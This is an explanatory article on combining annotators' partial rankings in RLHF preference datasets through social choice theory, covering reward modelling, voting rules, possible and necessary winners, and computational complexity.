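# Aggregating annotator feedback when each rater ranks only a few outputs

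## What does a human preference dataset record, and what does it leave out?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. A rater reads two or more outputs that a model has produced for the same prompt and reports which is best. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons, fit a scoring function to them, and adjust the model so that its outputs score highly. The method suits open-ended writing because people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at spelling it out in advance, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

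Raters often disagree, and a developer who trains one model on all their comparisons has to settle the disagreement somehow. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a problem for social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Unlike voters in a textbook election, who rank every candidate, each rater compares only a few outputs, and different raters may compare different ones. The developer has to derive a single training target from these partial rankings.

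### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a version of the pipeline that became standard. Its model, InstructGPT, began as GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. For 33,000 prompts, OpenAI then gave a contractor between four and nine model outputs to rank. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36. These comparisons are correlated because they come from one person looking at one prompt. When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Keeping each prompt's comparisons together during training prevented this.

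The reward model is a network that takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a score r(x, y). Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a rater prefers y to y′ on prompt x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded judgments as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

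L(r) = − Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where the sum runs over every record of a rater preferring y⁺ to y⁻ on prompt x. A pair with no record contributes no term. Whatever gap the reward model assigns to such a pair comes from the way the network generalises from pairs that raters did judge. The loss also depends only on differences, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing; OpenAI fixed the level by making the contractors' own answers average zero.

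In the last stage the language model itself changes. Write π(y | x) for the probability that it produces output y on prompt x, and π₀ for the model as it stood before this stage. Fine-tuning looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) ) ]

with prompts x from a training set and outputs y from π. The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the outputs that π produces, and it grows as the new model drifts from the old one. OpenAI included the penalty to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. (OpenAI's β multiplies the penalty; Halpern and colleagues write 1/β in the same place.)

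If π could take any form, the best policy would be proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ), so small errors in the scores matter. Suppose two outputs' scores differ by 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. When β = 0.1, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of that output relative to the other by e⁵, or about 148.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation in 2023. It uses no separate reward model and, as Conitzer and colleagues summarise it, optimises a loss directly on the preference labels. The method solves the formula above for r, which writes each score as a function of the ratio π(y | x)/π₀(y | x), plus a term that cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared. It then substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss.

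### Rankings, profiles and voting rules

Voting theory usually starts from fuller ballots than preference datasets record. A ranking orders all the outputs from best to worst, and a profile is the collection of all raters' rankings. A partial order compares some pairs of outputs and leaves others unordered. For instance, a rater who picks the best of four outputs orders three of the six pairs but leaves the three losers unordered. A profile is incomplete when it contains rankings that are only partly known.

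Conitzer and colleagues give a complete profile of 23 raters and three outputs that is small enough to work through by hand.

| Number of raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Plurality counts first places. B has nine, A eight and C six, so B wins.

The Borda rule gives an output one point each time a rater places another output below it. C gets two points from each of the six raters who put it first and one from each of the thirteen who put it second, for a total of 25, against 24 for B and 20 for A. C wins even though it has the fewest first places. Equivalently, C wins 25 of its 46 pairwise comparisons, the highest share of the three. The Borda rule matters here because, in an idealised case, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs in the same order.

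Other rules use head-to-head majorities. A beats B by 12 raters to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Copeland rule counts the contests each output wins. Each wins one, so all three tie. Maximin scores an output by its support in its worst contest, which is 8 for A, 11 for B and 10 for C, so B wins. A Condorcet winner is an output that beats each of the others, and this profile has none because the majorities form a cycle. If one of the four raters who reported A, B, C had put B above A, B would have beaten A by 12 to 11 and become the Condorcet winner.

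Instant runoff, which drops the output with the fewest first-place votes and counts again, elects A. Each of the three outputs therefore wins under some reasonable rule, even though every ballot is complete and free of noise.

### What the datasets hold

RLHF lacks complete ballots. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out that each evaluator sees only a small subset of the alternatives, and only a small subset of evaluators sees each alternative.

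The extreme case is Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, identify this average of fewer than three votes per user as an obstacle to learning what any one user values. Arena had passed three million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), but the log to August 2024 that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* had 1.8 million votes from 492,000 identifiers, still fewer than four votes per identifier. Arena exists to rank models, so its analysts pool votes across prompts, but each vote has the same form as a training comparison.

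Other projects collected more judgments per person or per pair. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of outputs on 5,323 prompts, with two experts and two crowdworkers judging each pair, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia asked raters to score outputs on five attributes instead of choosing between them, so a comparison is the difference between two scores. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) had 1,500 people converse with 21 models and score the answers from 1 to 100. For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, 3,603 people chose the best of four outputs (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The table's approximate numbers per rater are published totals divided by the number of raters.

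| Dataset | Outputs per prompt | Outputs one rater sees | Raters per pair | Rater identity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 4 to 9 | All of them, for roughly 800 prompts | Usually 1 | Kept within OpenAI | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Arena (January 2024) | 2 | Both, for about 3 prompts | 1 | Network address, hashed in the public log | Chiang and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
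| MultiPref | 2 per pair, about 2 pairs per prompt | Both, for about 180 pairs | 4 | Merged labels at first, individual labels later | Kaufmann and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | Both, for about 30 prompts in the released data | 3 to 5, of whom 3 kept | Merged labels at first, individual labels later | Wang and colleagues |
| PRISM | Up to 4, then 2 in later turns | All of them, for a median of 19 prompts | 1 | Pseudonym linked to a personal profile | Kirk and colleagues |
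| Community Alignment | 4 | All of them, for a median of 67 prompts | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Kept | Zhang, Milli and colleagues |

Meta's dataset is reported as 233,319 comparisons, but each one is a choice among four outputs. Each choice yields three pairs, about 700,000 in total, but doesn't record how the rater would rank the three outputs they didn't choose. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also call it the first preference dataset in which several people judge the same prompt. That claim seems inconsistent with MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had three or more raters per pair a year earlier. The new dataset's advance is that it has ten or more raters on thousands of prompts.

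Processing removes information too. Nvidia kept only the three ratings that agreed best for each sample, then dropped about a tenth of the samples because raters still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. About half of the annotations were left out of the release. This is quality control if disagreement is regarded as error, but Wang and colleagues allow that some differences reflect individual taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) later published the individual annotations for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, including the samples Nvidia had excluded, and found diverging preferences in over 30% of examples across the two. Datasets that link judgments to individual raters are still so rare that *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, went back to PRISM for its data.

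A comparison records which output a rater preferred, but not how strongly, as Kaufmann and colleagues stress, or whether the preferred output was any good. Arena also lets raters vote "tie" or "both are bad", and these made up 18.7% and 17.0% of the votes in the later log. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions never changed and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat over 2024. Comparisons seem to keep their meaning over time better than judgments of acceptability do, but a dataset made only of comparisons cannot show that raters have become harder to please.

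### Three kinds of gap

"Missing comparisons" can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

Preference datasets leave out the opinions of raters who did not judge a given pair. In MultiPref, four of the 227 raters judged each pair. Anyone who wants the other raters' opinions has to infer them from those four judgments or from the choices the other raters made on other pairs, and the second method requires a record of which rater made each choice. In Arena and PRISM, each prompt belongs to one person, so there is no second opinion on the same pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in many open datasets, diverse raters each judge a different set of outputs.

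The dataset also leaves out pairs that nobody judged. A prompt has practically endless possible outputs, and raters see between two and nine of them. The 106 fixed-version models in the Arena log could form 5,565 pairs, but raters compared only 2,231 of them. Some models were never on the site at the same time, and Arena deliberately concentrates votes on models of similar strength.

Some people may want outputs that no rater is ever shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models, using two value scales from the World Values Survey. People's choices varied widely on both scales, while the models' English answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends. When the team sampled sets of four outputs from a model in the ordinary way, 60–80% of the sets contained no answer at the traditional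 end, or none at the end that stresses economic and physical security.

To test how this affects training, the team took PRISM's prompts and original outputs, had an AI judge pick the output closer to a chosen value, and trained two Llama models on the result. The fine-tuned models beat the originals on that value at rates close to chance. The team then prompted one model to write four outputs representing diverse values for each prompt, and the win rates rose to around 70–90%. Because the same AI judge labelled the data and scored the outcome, the experiment isolates the effect of the available outputs but doesn't test how human labels would behave. The results do show that hiring more raters to judge the original outputs would have helped little.

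Finally, a preference dataset leaves out the people who were never asked. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well their judgments generalized by splitting the contractors into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The drop is small, but all five groups came through the same hiring process, so it is weak evidence about anyone else. PRISM reached people born in 75 countries, though all of them spoke English and the sample still leaned white, Western and educated. Arena is open to anyone, but the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes on fixed-version models. More comparisons from the same people would not show what other people prefer.

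Developers can also have a language model compare outputs. In constitutional AI, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, a feedback model reads a prompt, two outputs and some written principles, and its probability of choosing each output becomes a training record for the reward model. These labels can cover pairs that no person judged, but they add no human raters. Halpern and colleagues also observe that someone had to do some aggregation to produce the principles.

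The February 2026 version of Meta's Community Alignment paper describes the use of both AI and human labels. An AI judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the labels for the training experiments. When checked against 120 comparisons labelled by hand, it was right 86% of the time on one value scale and 78% on the other. For the dataset itself, which was meant to capture how people differ, Meta paid human raters $28 to $90 an hour. This is a research release and doesn't show what mix of labels Meta used for its deployed models. Developers have tended to disclose little about that mix. Wang and colleagues noted in 2024 that Meta had reported over a million binary comparisons for Llama 2, but for Llama 3 only a combined figure of 10 million samples for supervised fine-tuning and preference modelling.

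## When do incomplete rankings already settle which output wins?

Before collecting more labels or guessing the missing ones, a developer can check whether those labels could change which output wins. The existing rankings already determine the winner if one output would win no matter how the raters ranked the outputs they never saw. *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (Konczak and Lang, 2005) provided formal definitions of this idea.

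### Completions and winners

Each rater's report is a partial order. A full ranking completes it if the ranking keeps every comparison the rater made and puts the remaining pairs in some order. A completion of the profile takes one such ranking for each rater, chosen independently of the others. For a given voting rule:

- A possible winner wins in at least one completion.
- A necessary winner wins in every completion.

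Every completion of the rankings has a winner, so there is always at least one possible winner, but there may be no necessary winner. A new comparison can only rule completions out, so as reports arrive, the set of possible winners can only shrink and the set of necessary winners can only grow. (Konczak and Lang's paper prints the relation for necessary winners backwards.) Once the two sets are the same, no further report can change the result, and the questioning can stop.

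When outputs tie for first place, Konczak and Lang count each of them as a winner. Xia and Conitzer (2011), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, call these outputs co-winners and separately define a unique winner, which wins alone. Here, "winner" includes co-winners unless preceded by "unique". An output is a necessary unique winner exactly when no other output is a possible co-winner. There is no matching test for necessary co-winners, because an output can lose even when no other output is a possible unique winner. Suppose one rater ranks B, C, A and another ranks C, B, A. Under plurality, B and C tie, so neither is a possible unique winner, but A still loses. Xia and Conitzer also found a mistake in the 2005 method for computing possible winners, but it doesn't affect the definitions.

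Lang's survey *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* gives a small example with three outputs, a, b and c. Rater 1 reports only that a is best. Rater 2 reports only that b beats a. Rater 3 gives the full ranking c, a, b. Two rankings fit the first report, three fit the second and one fits the third, so there are six possible completions. Lang gives the Condorcet and plurality results, and the Borda column comes from counting points.

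| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Condorcet winner | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | c b a | c a b | c | c | c |
| a b c | b c a | c a b | none | a, b, c tie | a, b, c tie |
| a b c | b a c | c a b | a | a, b, c tie | a |
| a c b | c b a | c a b | c | c | c |
| a c b | b c a | c a b | c | a, b, c tie | c |
| a c b | b a c | c a b | a | a, b, c tie | a |

Under plurality, c is a necessary winner because it wins or ties for first in every row. It isn't a necessary unique winner, because it ties with b in four of the six rows, and b wins those rows if ties go to b. Under the Borda rule, there is no necessary winner.

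Now suppose rater 2 also ranks a above c. Only the third and sixth rows remain, so a becomes the necessary Condorcet winner and the necessary unique Borda winner, even though rater 1's order of b and c is still unknown.

### What happens with one comparison per rater?

Preference datasets are much sparser than this. Suppose 102 raters each compare one pair drawn from four outputs, A, B, C and D, with 17 raters for each pair. Suppose also that the raters of each pair all agree: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. A has then won all 51 of its comparisons, and D has lost all 51 of its comparisons.

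The following completion respects every one of those reports. The last four columns show the Borda points from each rater in the group.

| Report from 17 raters | Completed ranking | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | D C A B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| A beats C | D B A C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A beats D | A D B C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B beats C | D B C A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B beats D | B D C A | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
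| C beats D | C D B A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total for 102 raters | | 85 | 153 | 119 | 255 |

D wins easily and A comes last. D has 51 first places against 17 for each of the other outputs, and it beats each of them head to head by 85 raters to 17. It therefore also wins under plurality, Copeland and maximin, so switching to one of those rules doesn't help A.

A would score 306 and D would score 0 if all 102 raters instead held the ranking A, B, C, D. B or C can also win if every rater places it as high as the reports allow. All four outputs are therefore possible winners, and none is a necessary winner.

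The reports constrain so little because A's win over B shows only that the rater doesn't put A last. Each of the 17 raters who compared A and D directly gives A a lead of at least one point. The 68 who saw only one of the two may each give D a lead of up to two points, and the 17 who saw neither may each give D a lead of up to three. In the worst case for A, the sum is 17 − 136 − 51 = −170, which is the gap in the table.

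More raters would not change this. With four outputs, every rater who did not report A over D can give D a lead of at least two points, so A is safe from D only if at least two thirds of all raters reported A over D. A would need the same share against B and against C, which is impossible when each rater makes one comparison. With more outputs, the required share rises. For a Condorcet winner, Konczak and Lang's test requires that, for each rival, more than half of all raters reported preferring the output to that rival. With three or more outputs, no output can pass that test if each rater makes only one comparison.

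### What a gap in the ranking means

Completing a ranking makes sense only if the rater has an opinion that the record lacks. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2010), in *Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation*, distinguish this from incomparability, as when someone declines to rank a biography against a novel. Most gaps in preference data are unrecorded opinions. *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation* (2016) notes that raters could evaluate the other alternatives, but nobody asks them to. A "tie" vote on Arena fits neither case. It records a judgment, and treating the pair as unordered would discard it.

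The type of ballot determines where unranked outputs may be placed in a rater's ranking. The table combines the ballot types in Lang's survey with those in *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (Chakraborty, Delemazure and colleagues, 2020).

| Type | What raters report | Where an unranked output may go | Counterpart in preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing votes | Some rank everything, others nothing | Anywhere in the silent raters' rankings | InstructGPT, where usually one contractor ranked a prompt's outputs |
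| Missing candidates | All rank the same outputs, then new ones appear | Anywhere | Outputs generated after labelling ended |
| Truncated ballot | The top few | Below the ranked ones | The best of four outputs shown |
| Doubly truncated ballot | The top few and the bottom few | Between the two groups | The best and worst of those shown |
| Partitioned preference | Groups in order, with no order inside a group | Within its own group | Scores in which several outputs are level |
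| Incomplete list, or partial chain | A ranking of the outputs they know | Anywhere | A comparison of two outputs out of many |

Lang stresses the difference between truncated ballots, where a voter who names a top three has placed everyone else lower, and incomplete lists, where a person who ranks three films may not have seen the best one. The same record can be both. When an annotator picks the best of four outputs in Meta's Community Alignment dataset, the choice is a truncated ballot over those four and an incomplete list over everything else the model might have written.

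Treating incomplete lists as truncated ballots can produce a winner that the reports don't establish. If the 102 reports were truncated ballots, A would have 51 first places, B 34, C 17 and D none, so A would be the necessary unique winner under plurality. But if the same reports are treated as incomplete lists, D can still win. *Ranking with Confidence* (2026) objects to the common practice of placing unranked candidates last because it treats a lack of knowledge as disapproval. The practice also favours the outputs the developer showed most often.

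Lang thinks the concepts are poorly suited to incomplete lists, such as comparisons of a few outputs, because typically "almost all candidates are possible winners". Even much denser data can leave the winner undecided. Chakraborty and colleagues collected up to 28 pairwise judgments on eight desserts, enough to cover every pair, from each of 228 people. They also took ratings of up to 24 kinds of travel attraction from 5,456 users. Both datasets had several possible winners under plurality, Borda and 2-approval, a rule that gives one point to each voter's top two.

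### Where the concepts do decide

Plurality with votes still to come is the easiest case. Let s(x) be the number of first places output x has so far and let u be the number of raters who have yet to vote. Lang gives these tests:

- x is a necessary winner if s(x) ≥ s(y) + u for every other output y.
- x is a possible winner if s(x) + u ≥ s(y) for every other output y.

Suppose ten raters will each choose the best of the same four outputs. After seven votes, A has 4, B has 2, C has 1 and D has none. D can reach only 3, so it can't win. B could still overtake A, and C could still tie. If the eighth vote goes to A, A leads B 5 to 2 with two votes left, so A has won and the last two raters need not be asked.

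The test works because each rater sees all four outputs and the number of raters is fixed in advance. Lang points out that all-or-nothing notions stop making sense when the electorate is open. This matters for training data because eight votes that can settle what ten raters think can't settle what a model's future users think.

Adding new outputs can also make it impossible for some of the original ones to win. In another of Lang's examples, 12 voters have given a 5 first places, b 4 and c 3, and a new candidate y then enters, with ties broken in the order a, b, c, y. Candidate b can still win if two or three of a's supporters switch to y. Candidate c can't win, because a and b would both have to fall to 2, which would give y at least five votes to c's three. Under any reasonable rule the new candidate is a possible winner, so the winner is never settled once a model produces new outputs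 during fine-tuning.

Partial results can rule out an output before they identify the winner. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026), in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, call such an output a necessary loser. In one of their examples, under the Copeland rule, candidate a has already won three contests. Candidate c has one win and d has none, and each has only one contest left, so neither can catch up. Their work extends *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025), on finding minimal sets of comparisons that guarantee a win.

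For the Borda rule with n raters and m outputs, Contet and colleagues show that n(m − 1) + 1 well-chosen comparisons always suffice to prove that a losing output has lost. With 102 raters and four outputs, that is 307 of the 612 comparisons in a complete profile. The example above has 102 comparisons, selected without knowledge of the rest.

### Is it too cautious to consider every completion?

The completion in which D wins is logically consistent but implausible. It requires all 85 raters who weren't asked to compare A and D to prefer D, even though all 17 who were asked preferred A. If the developer assigned raters to pairs at random, the chance of picking exactly the 17 who prefer A is about 1 in 10¹⁹. Even if the 102 raters were evenly split, 17 chosen at random would all prefer A only about once in 650,000 draws.

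So random assignment gives strong evidence that most of these raters prefer A to D, without any assumption that they think alike on other matters. The tests for possible and necessary winners don't use this evidence because they treat every way of completing the rankings equally. The argument fails when people choose what they judge, as Arena's visitors do by writing their own prompts.

A second way to narrow the possible completions is to assume that raters' rankings share a structure. In *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information*, Imber, Israel and colleagues (2023) place candidates at known points in a space, and each voter ranks them by distance from an ideal point. With m candidates and d dimensions, the number of possible rankings grows at most in proportion to m²ᵈ, far more slowly than the m! orders that an empty ballot allows.

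Suppose A, B, C and D lie at equal intervals along a line, in that order, and no rater sits exactly halfway between two of them. Then only six of the 24 rankings are possible, and a rater who prefers A to B must hold the full ranking A, B, C, D. D can score at most 51 points and A at least 119, so D can't win. C always trails B by at least 17 points, so C can't win either. B can still win, because most raters might sit nearer to B, so even this strong assumption leaves A a possible winner but not a necessary one.

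This assumption would also need evidence. Preference datasets don't include known positions for the outputs, and Imber and colleagues note that any complete profile fits some spatial arrangement with enough dimensions. Four dimensions are always enough for four outputs.

The third option is to infer missing rankings from the other ballots. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (2019) contrasts worst-case completion with methods that assume missing comparisons follow the same distribution as observed ones. *Map of Elections* (2024) explicitly makes a similar assumption, that voters who agree at the top also rank similarly lower down, and extends a truncated ballot by copying the next candidate from a randomly chosen ballot with the same beginning. It is hard to identify in advance which similarities between voters matter, and *Artificial Delegates Resolve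 Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) warns that demographic similarity may not predict preferences reliably.

Duchin and Tapp (2026), in *An autocomplete model for elections*, tested whether such patterns help. They trained several methods on ballots from 282 Scottish local contests with seven candidates, using only the ballots that ranked at most four. They compared the complete ballots each method generated with those that voters had cast. Their autocomplete method, which records how often each candidate immediately follows each of the others, came closer to the real ballots than a benchmark that ordered the missing candidates at random. Methods based on rank positions or on head-to-head counts did not beat the benchmark.

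The result shows that other people's ballots can carry information about a missing preference, but it transfers poorly to comparisons of two outputs. Scottish voters saw the whole list of candidates and chose how many to rank. If a rater has seen only A and B, preferring A doesn't show whether C and D belong between them. Pairwise data therefore lack the information about neighbouring candidates that autocomplete relies on, and are more like the head-to-head counts that failed.

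## How hard is it to compute the possible and necessary winners?

When a rater has compared two outputs out of four, 12 full rankings agree with the report. The 102 such reports in the earlier example therefore have 12¹⁰² completions, about 10¹¹⁰, which is too many for any computer to check one by one. Some voting rules have a usable test for possible and necessary winners that avoids listing the completions, but there is strong reason to doubt that one exists for others.

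A yes-or-no problem is in P if some algorithm always answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. It is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has such a proof. "Is A a possible winner?" is in NP for any rule whose winner can be computed in polynomial time, because a completion of the rankings in which A wins is a proof of "yes". "Is A a necessary winner?" is in coNP for the same rules, because a completion in which A loses is a proof of "no". The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and the coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield such algorithms for all the others, but nobody knows of any. These labels describe the worst case as the input grows, so a particular dataset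 can be easy even when the problem is NP-complete.

### Results for each voting rule

Xia and Conitzer worked out the complexity for most of the common rules when the number of outputs is unlimited and every rater counts equally. These include veto, which elects the output with the fewest last places, and k-approval, which extends 2-approval to each rater's top k. Bucklin finds, for each output, the smallest k such that more than half of the raters place it in their top k, and elects the output with the lowest k. Ranked pairs takes the head-to-head results from most lopsided to closest, fixes each one unless it contradicts those already fixed, and elects the output at the top of the resulting order. A voting tree is a knockout tournament in which a majority vote decides each match. Plurality with runoff holds a majority vote between the two outputs with the most first places.

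| Rule | Possible winner | Necessary winner | Unordered pairs per ranking that are enough for hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | P | P | – |
| Borda | NP-complete | P | 4 |
| k-approval, k ≥ 2 | NP-complete | P | 4 |
| Bucklin | NP-complete | P | 16 |
| Maximin | NP-complete | P | A constant |
| Copeland | NP-complete | coNP-complete | 8 |
| Ranked pairs | NP-complete | coNP-complete | A constant |
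| Voting trees, including balanced ones | NP-complete | coNP-complete | A constant |
| Plurality with runoff | P (unique winner: NP-complete) | coNP-complete (unique winner: P) | 4, for necessary winners |
| Instant runoff | NP-complete | coNP-complete | – |

The results for instant runoff are older and come from work on strategic voting. Surprisingly, the last column shows that finding the possible winners under the Borda rule is NP-complete even when every rater has ranked all but four pairs, so collecting nearly complete rankings does not remove the worst-case hardness.

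Plurality, veto, k-approval and Borda are all positional scoring rules, which award a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking. Konczak and Lang claimed in 2005 that possible and necessary winners could both be computed in polynomial time for all such rules. Xia and Conitzer later found a mistake. The claim about necessary winners still holds, with a new proof, but the claim about possible winners is false for Borda unless P equals NP. Betzler and Dorn, followed by Baumeister and Rothe, completed the classification, which Chakraborty and colleagues state as a theorem. It covers every "pure" scoring rule, meaning one whose list of points for m + 1 outputs is the list for m outputs with one more value inserted. The necessary-winner problem is in P for all pure rules, while the possible-winner problem is in P for plurality and veto and NP-complete for the rest.

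### An algorithm for necessary Borda winners

To test whether A is a necessary Borda winner, one looks for a rival that could beat it. For each rival W:

1. For each rater, find the completion that is worst for A against W, meaning the one with the largest value of W's points minus A's points.
2. Add up these differences over all raters.
3. If the sum is above zero, W beats A in some completion, so A is not a necessary winner.

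A is a necessary winner if no rival has a sum above zero, and a necessary unique winner if every sum is below zero. The addition in step 2 is valid because a Borda score is a sum over raters and each rater's ranking can be completed independently.

Step 1 has a formula. Let m be the number of outputs. Let up(W) be the number of outputs the rater ranks above W, counting W itself, and let down(A) be the number the rater ranks below A, counting A itself. Both counts include orderings that follow by transitivity.

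- If the report does not place A above W, then W can rise to position up(W) while A sinks to position m + 1 − down(A). W's lead is m + 1 − down(A) − up(W).
- If the report does place A above W, the worst completion for A puts the two as close together as possible. With b outputs that must lie between them, W's lead is −(b + 1).

Three raters give partial rankings of four outputs, A, B, C and D. Rater 1 reports only that A is best. Rater 2 ranks A over B over C, and rater 3 ranks B over A over C. Neither rater 2 nor rater 3 has seen D.

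| Rater | Report | B's largest lead over A | C's largest lead over A | D's largest lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A above B, C and D | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | A above B above C | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | B above A above C | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum | | 0 | −4 | 2 |

D can beat A by two points, so A is not a necessary winner. If rater 3 sees D and places it below A, the third row changes to 1, −1 and −1, and the sums become −1, −4 and −1. A is then the necessary unique winner, even though rater 1 has ordered only three of the six pairs and rater 2 has never seen D.

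The second case of the formula matters in this example. B can't tie A, even though A's lowest possible total and B's highest possible total are both 7. A falls to 7 only if rater 2 puts D above A, and B reaches 7 only if rater 2 puts B above D. Since rater 2 prefers A to B, these can't both happen. Konczak and Lang had already handled the first case, where W and A move independently, and Xia and Conitzer added the second.

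For other scoring rules, the second case takes a little more work because the points don't fall by equal steps. Under plurality, rater 2 puts B one point behind A if A comes first, but leaves them level if D comes first, since neither then scores. The algorithm tries every position that A, W and the outputs between them can occupy as a block, and keeps the one that is best for W.

Maximin and Bucklin also allow a rater-by-rater calculation. For maximin, the test fixes a rival W and an opponent V against which A should do badly. For each such choice, the completion of a rater's ranking that most damages A doesn't depend on the other raters. Copeland scores can't be separated by rater in this way, because an output gains a point when more than half of the raters prefer it to another output, and whether one rater's ranking changes that result depends on everyone else's.

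### Why are possible winners harder?

A necessary winner fails as soon as one rival beats it, so the algorithm can examine rivals separately and use a different completion for each. A possible winner has to match all its rivals in the same completion. Passing each test separately is not enough, as a profile with only one unordered pair can show:

- Rater 1 ranks A, D, B, C.
- Rater 2 ranks C, B, A, D.
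- Rater 3 puts B and C in the first two places, in an unknown order, then A, then D.

A has 5 Borda points in either completion. If rater 3 puts C first, A ties with B, but C has 6. If rater 3 puts B first, A ties with C, but B has 6. So A is not a possible winner, even though it can tie with either rival.

If only one pair is unordered, anyone can check both completions. The problem gets hard when many raters leave pairs unordered and each choice of order helps one output but hurts another. Xia and Conitzer's proof for the Borda rule is a reduction from exact cover by 3-sets, a problem known to be NP-complete. In that problem, we are given a set of elements and a list of triples drawn from it, and must decide whether some of the triples cover every element exactly once.

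The proof builds an election from any such puzzle. The election has an output c, whose chances of winning are in question, a strong rival w, one output for each element, an auxiliary output d and some fillers. Each triple becomes one rater, who ranks the triple's three outputs above d but has not compared w with any of these four, which leaves four pairs unordered. Further raters with complete rankings set the scores. If there are q elements and every triple's rater puts w above the four, w leads c by 4q/3 points, and each element's output trails c by one point.

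For c to win, w has to lose 4q/3 points. Each time w drops below one of the four outputs in a rater's ranking, w loses a point and that output gains one. An element's output can gain only one point if c is to win, so w can drop below each element at most once across all the raters. w loses at most q points this way, and the remaining q/3 have to come from dropping below d. But w can't drop below d without dropping below all three elements of that rater's triple. So c wins only if w drops to the bottom of the group for exactly q/3 triples that share no element, and those triples form an exact cover.

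Suppose there are six elements and the triples are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5}. The rival w starts eight points ahead of c. Moving w below all four outputs in the first two raters' rankings removes this lead and gives every element one point, so c ties for first place. Doing the same in the first and third raters' rankings also lowers w's score by eight points, but element 3 gains two points and overtakes c.

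Each of these raters has five possible completions, because w can take one of five places relative to a fixed order of four outputs. Thirty such raters together have 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, possible combinations of completions. The proof for k-approval is similar but uses a different problem, 3-SAT, and the raters' choices represent the truth values of its logical variables.

### What makes the problem easier?

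The most useful restriction for preference data is a limit on the number of outputs. If that number is fixed and raters count equally, both problems can be solved in polynomial time for every rule that runs in polynomial time. This is because the winner depends only on how many raters hold each ranking. Four outputs have 24 possible rankings, and the number of ways to divide n raters among them grows roughly as n²³. For each division, an algorithm can check whether it is consistent with the raters' partial rankings and which output wins. This takes polynomial time, but the exponent is far too large for the method to be practical in this form.

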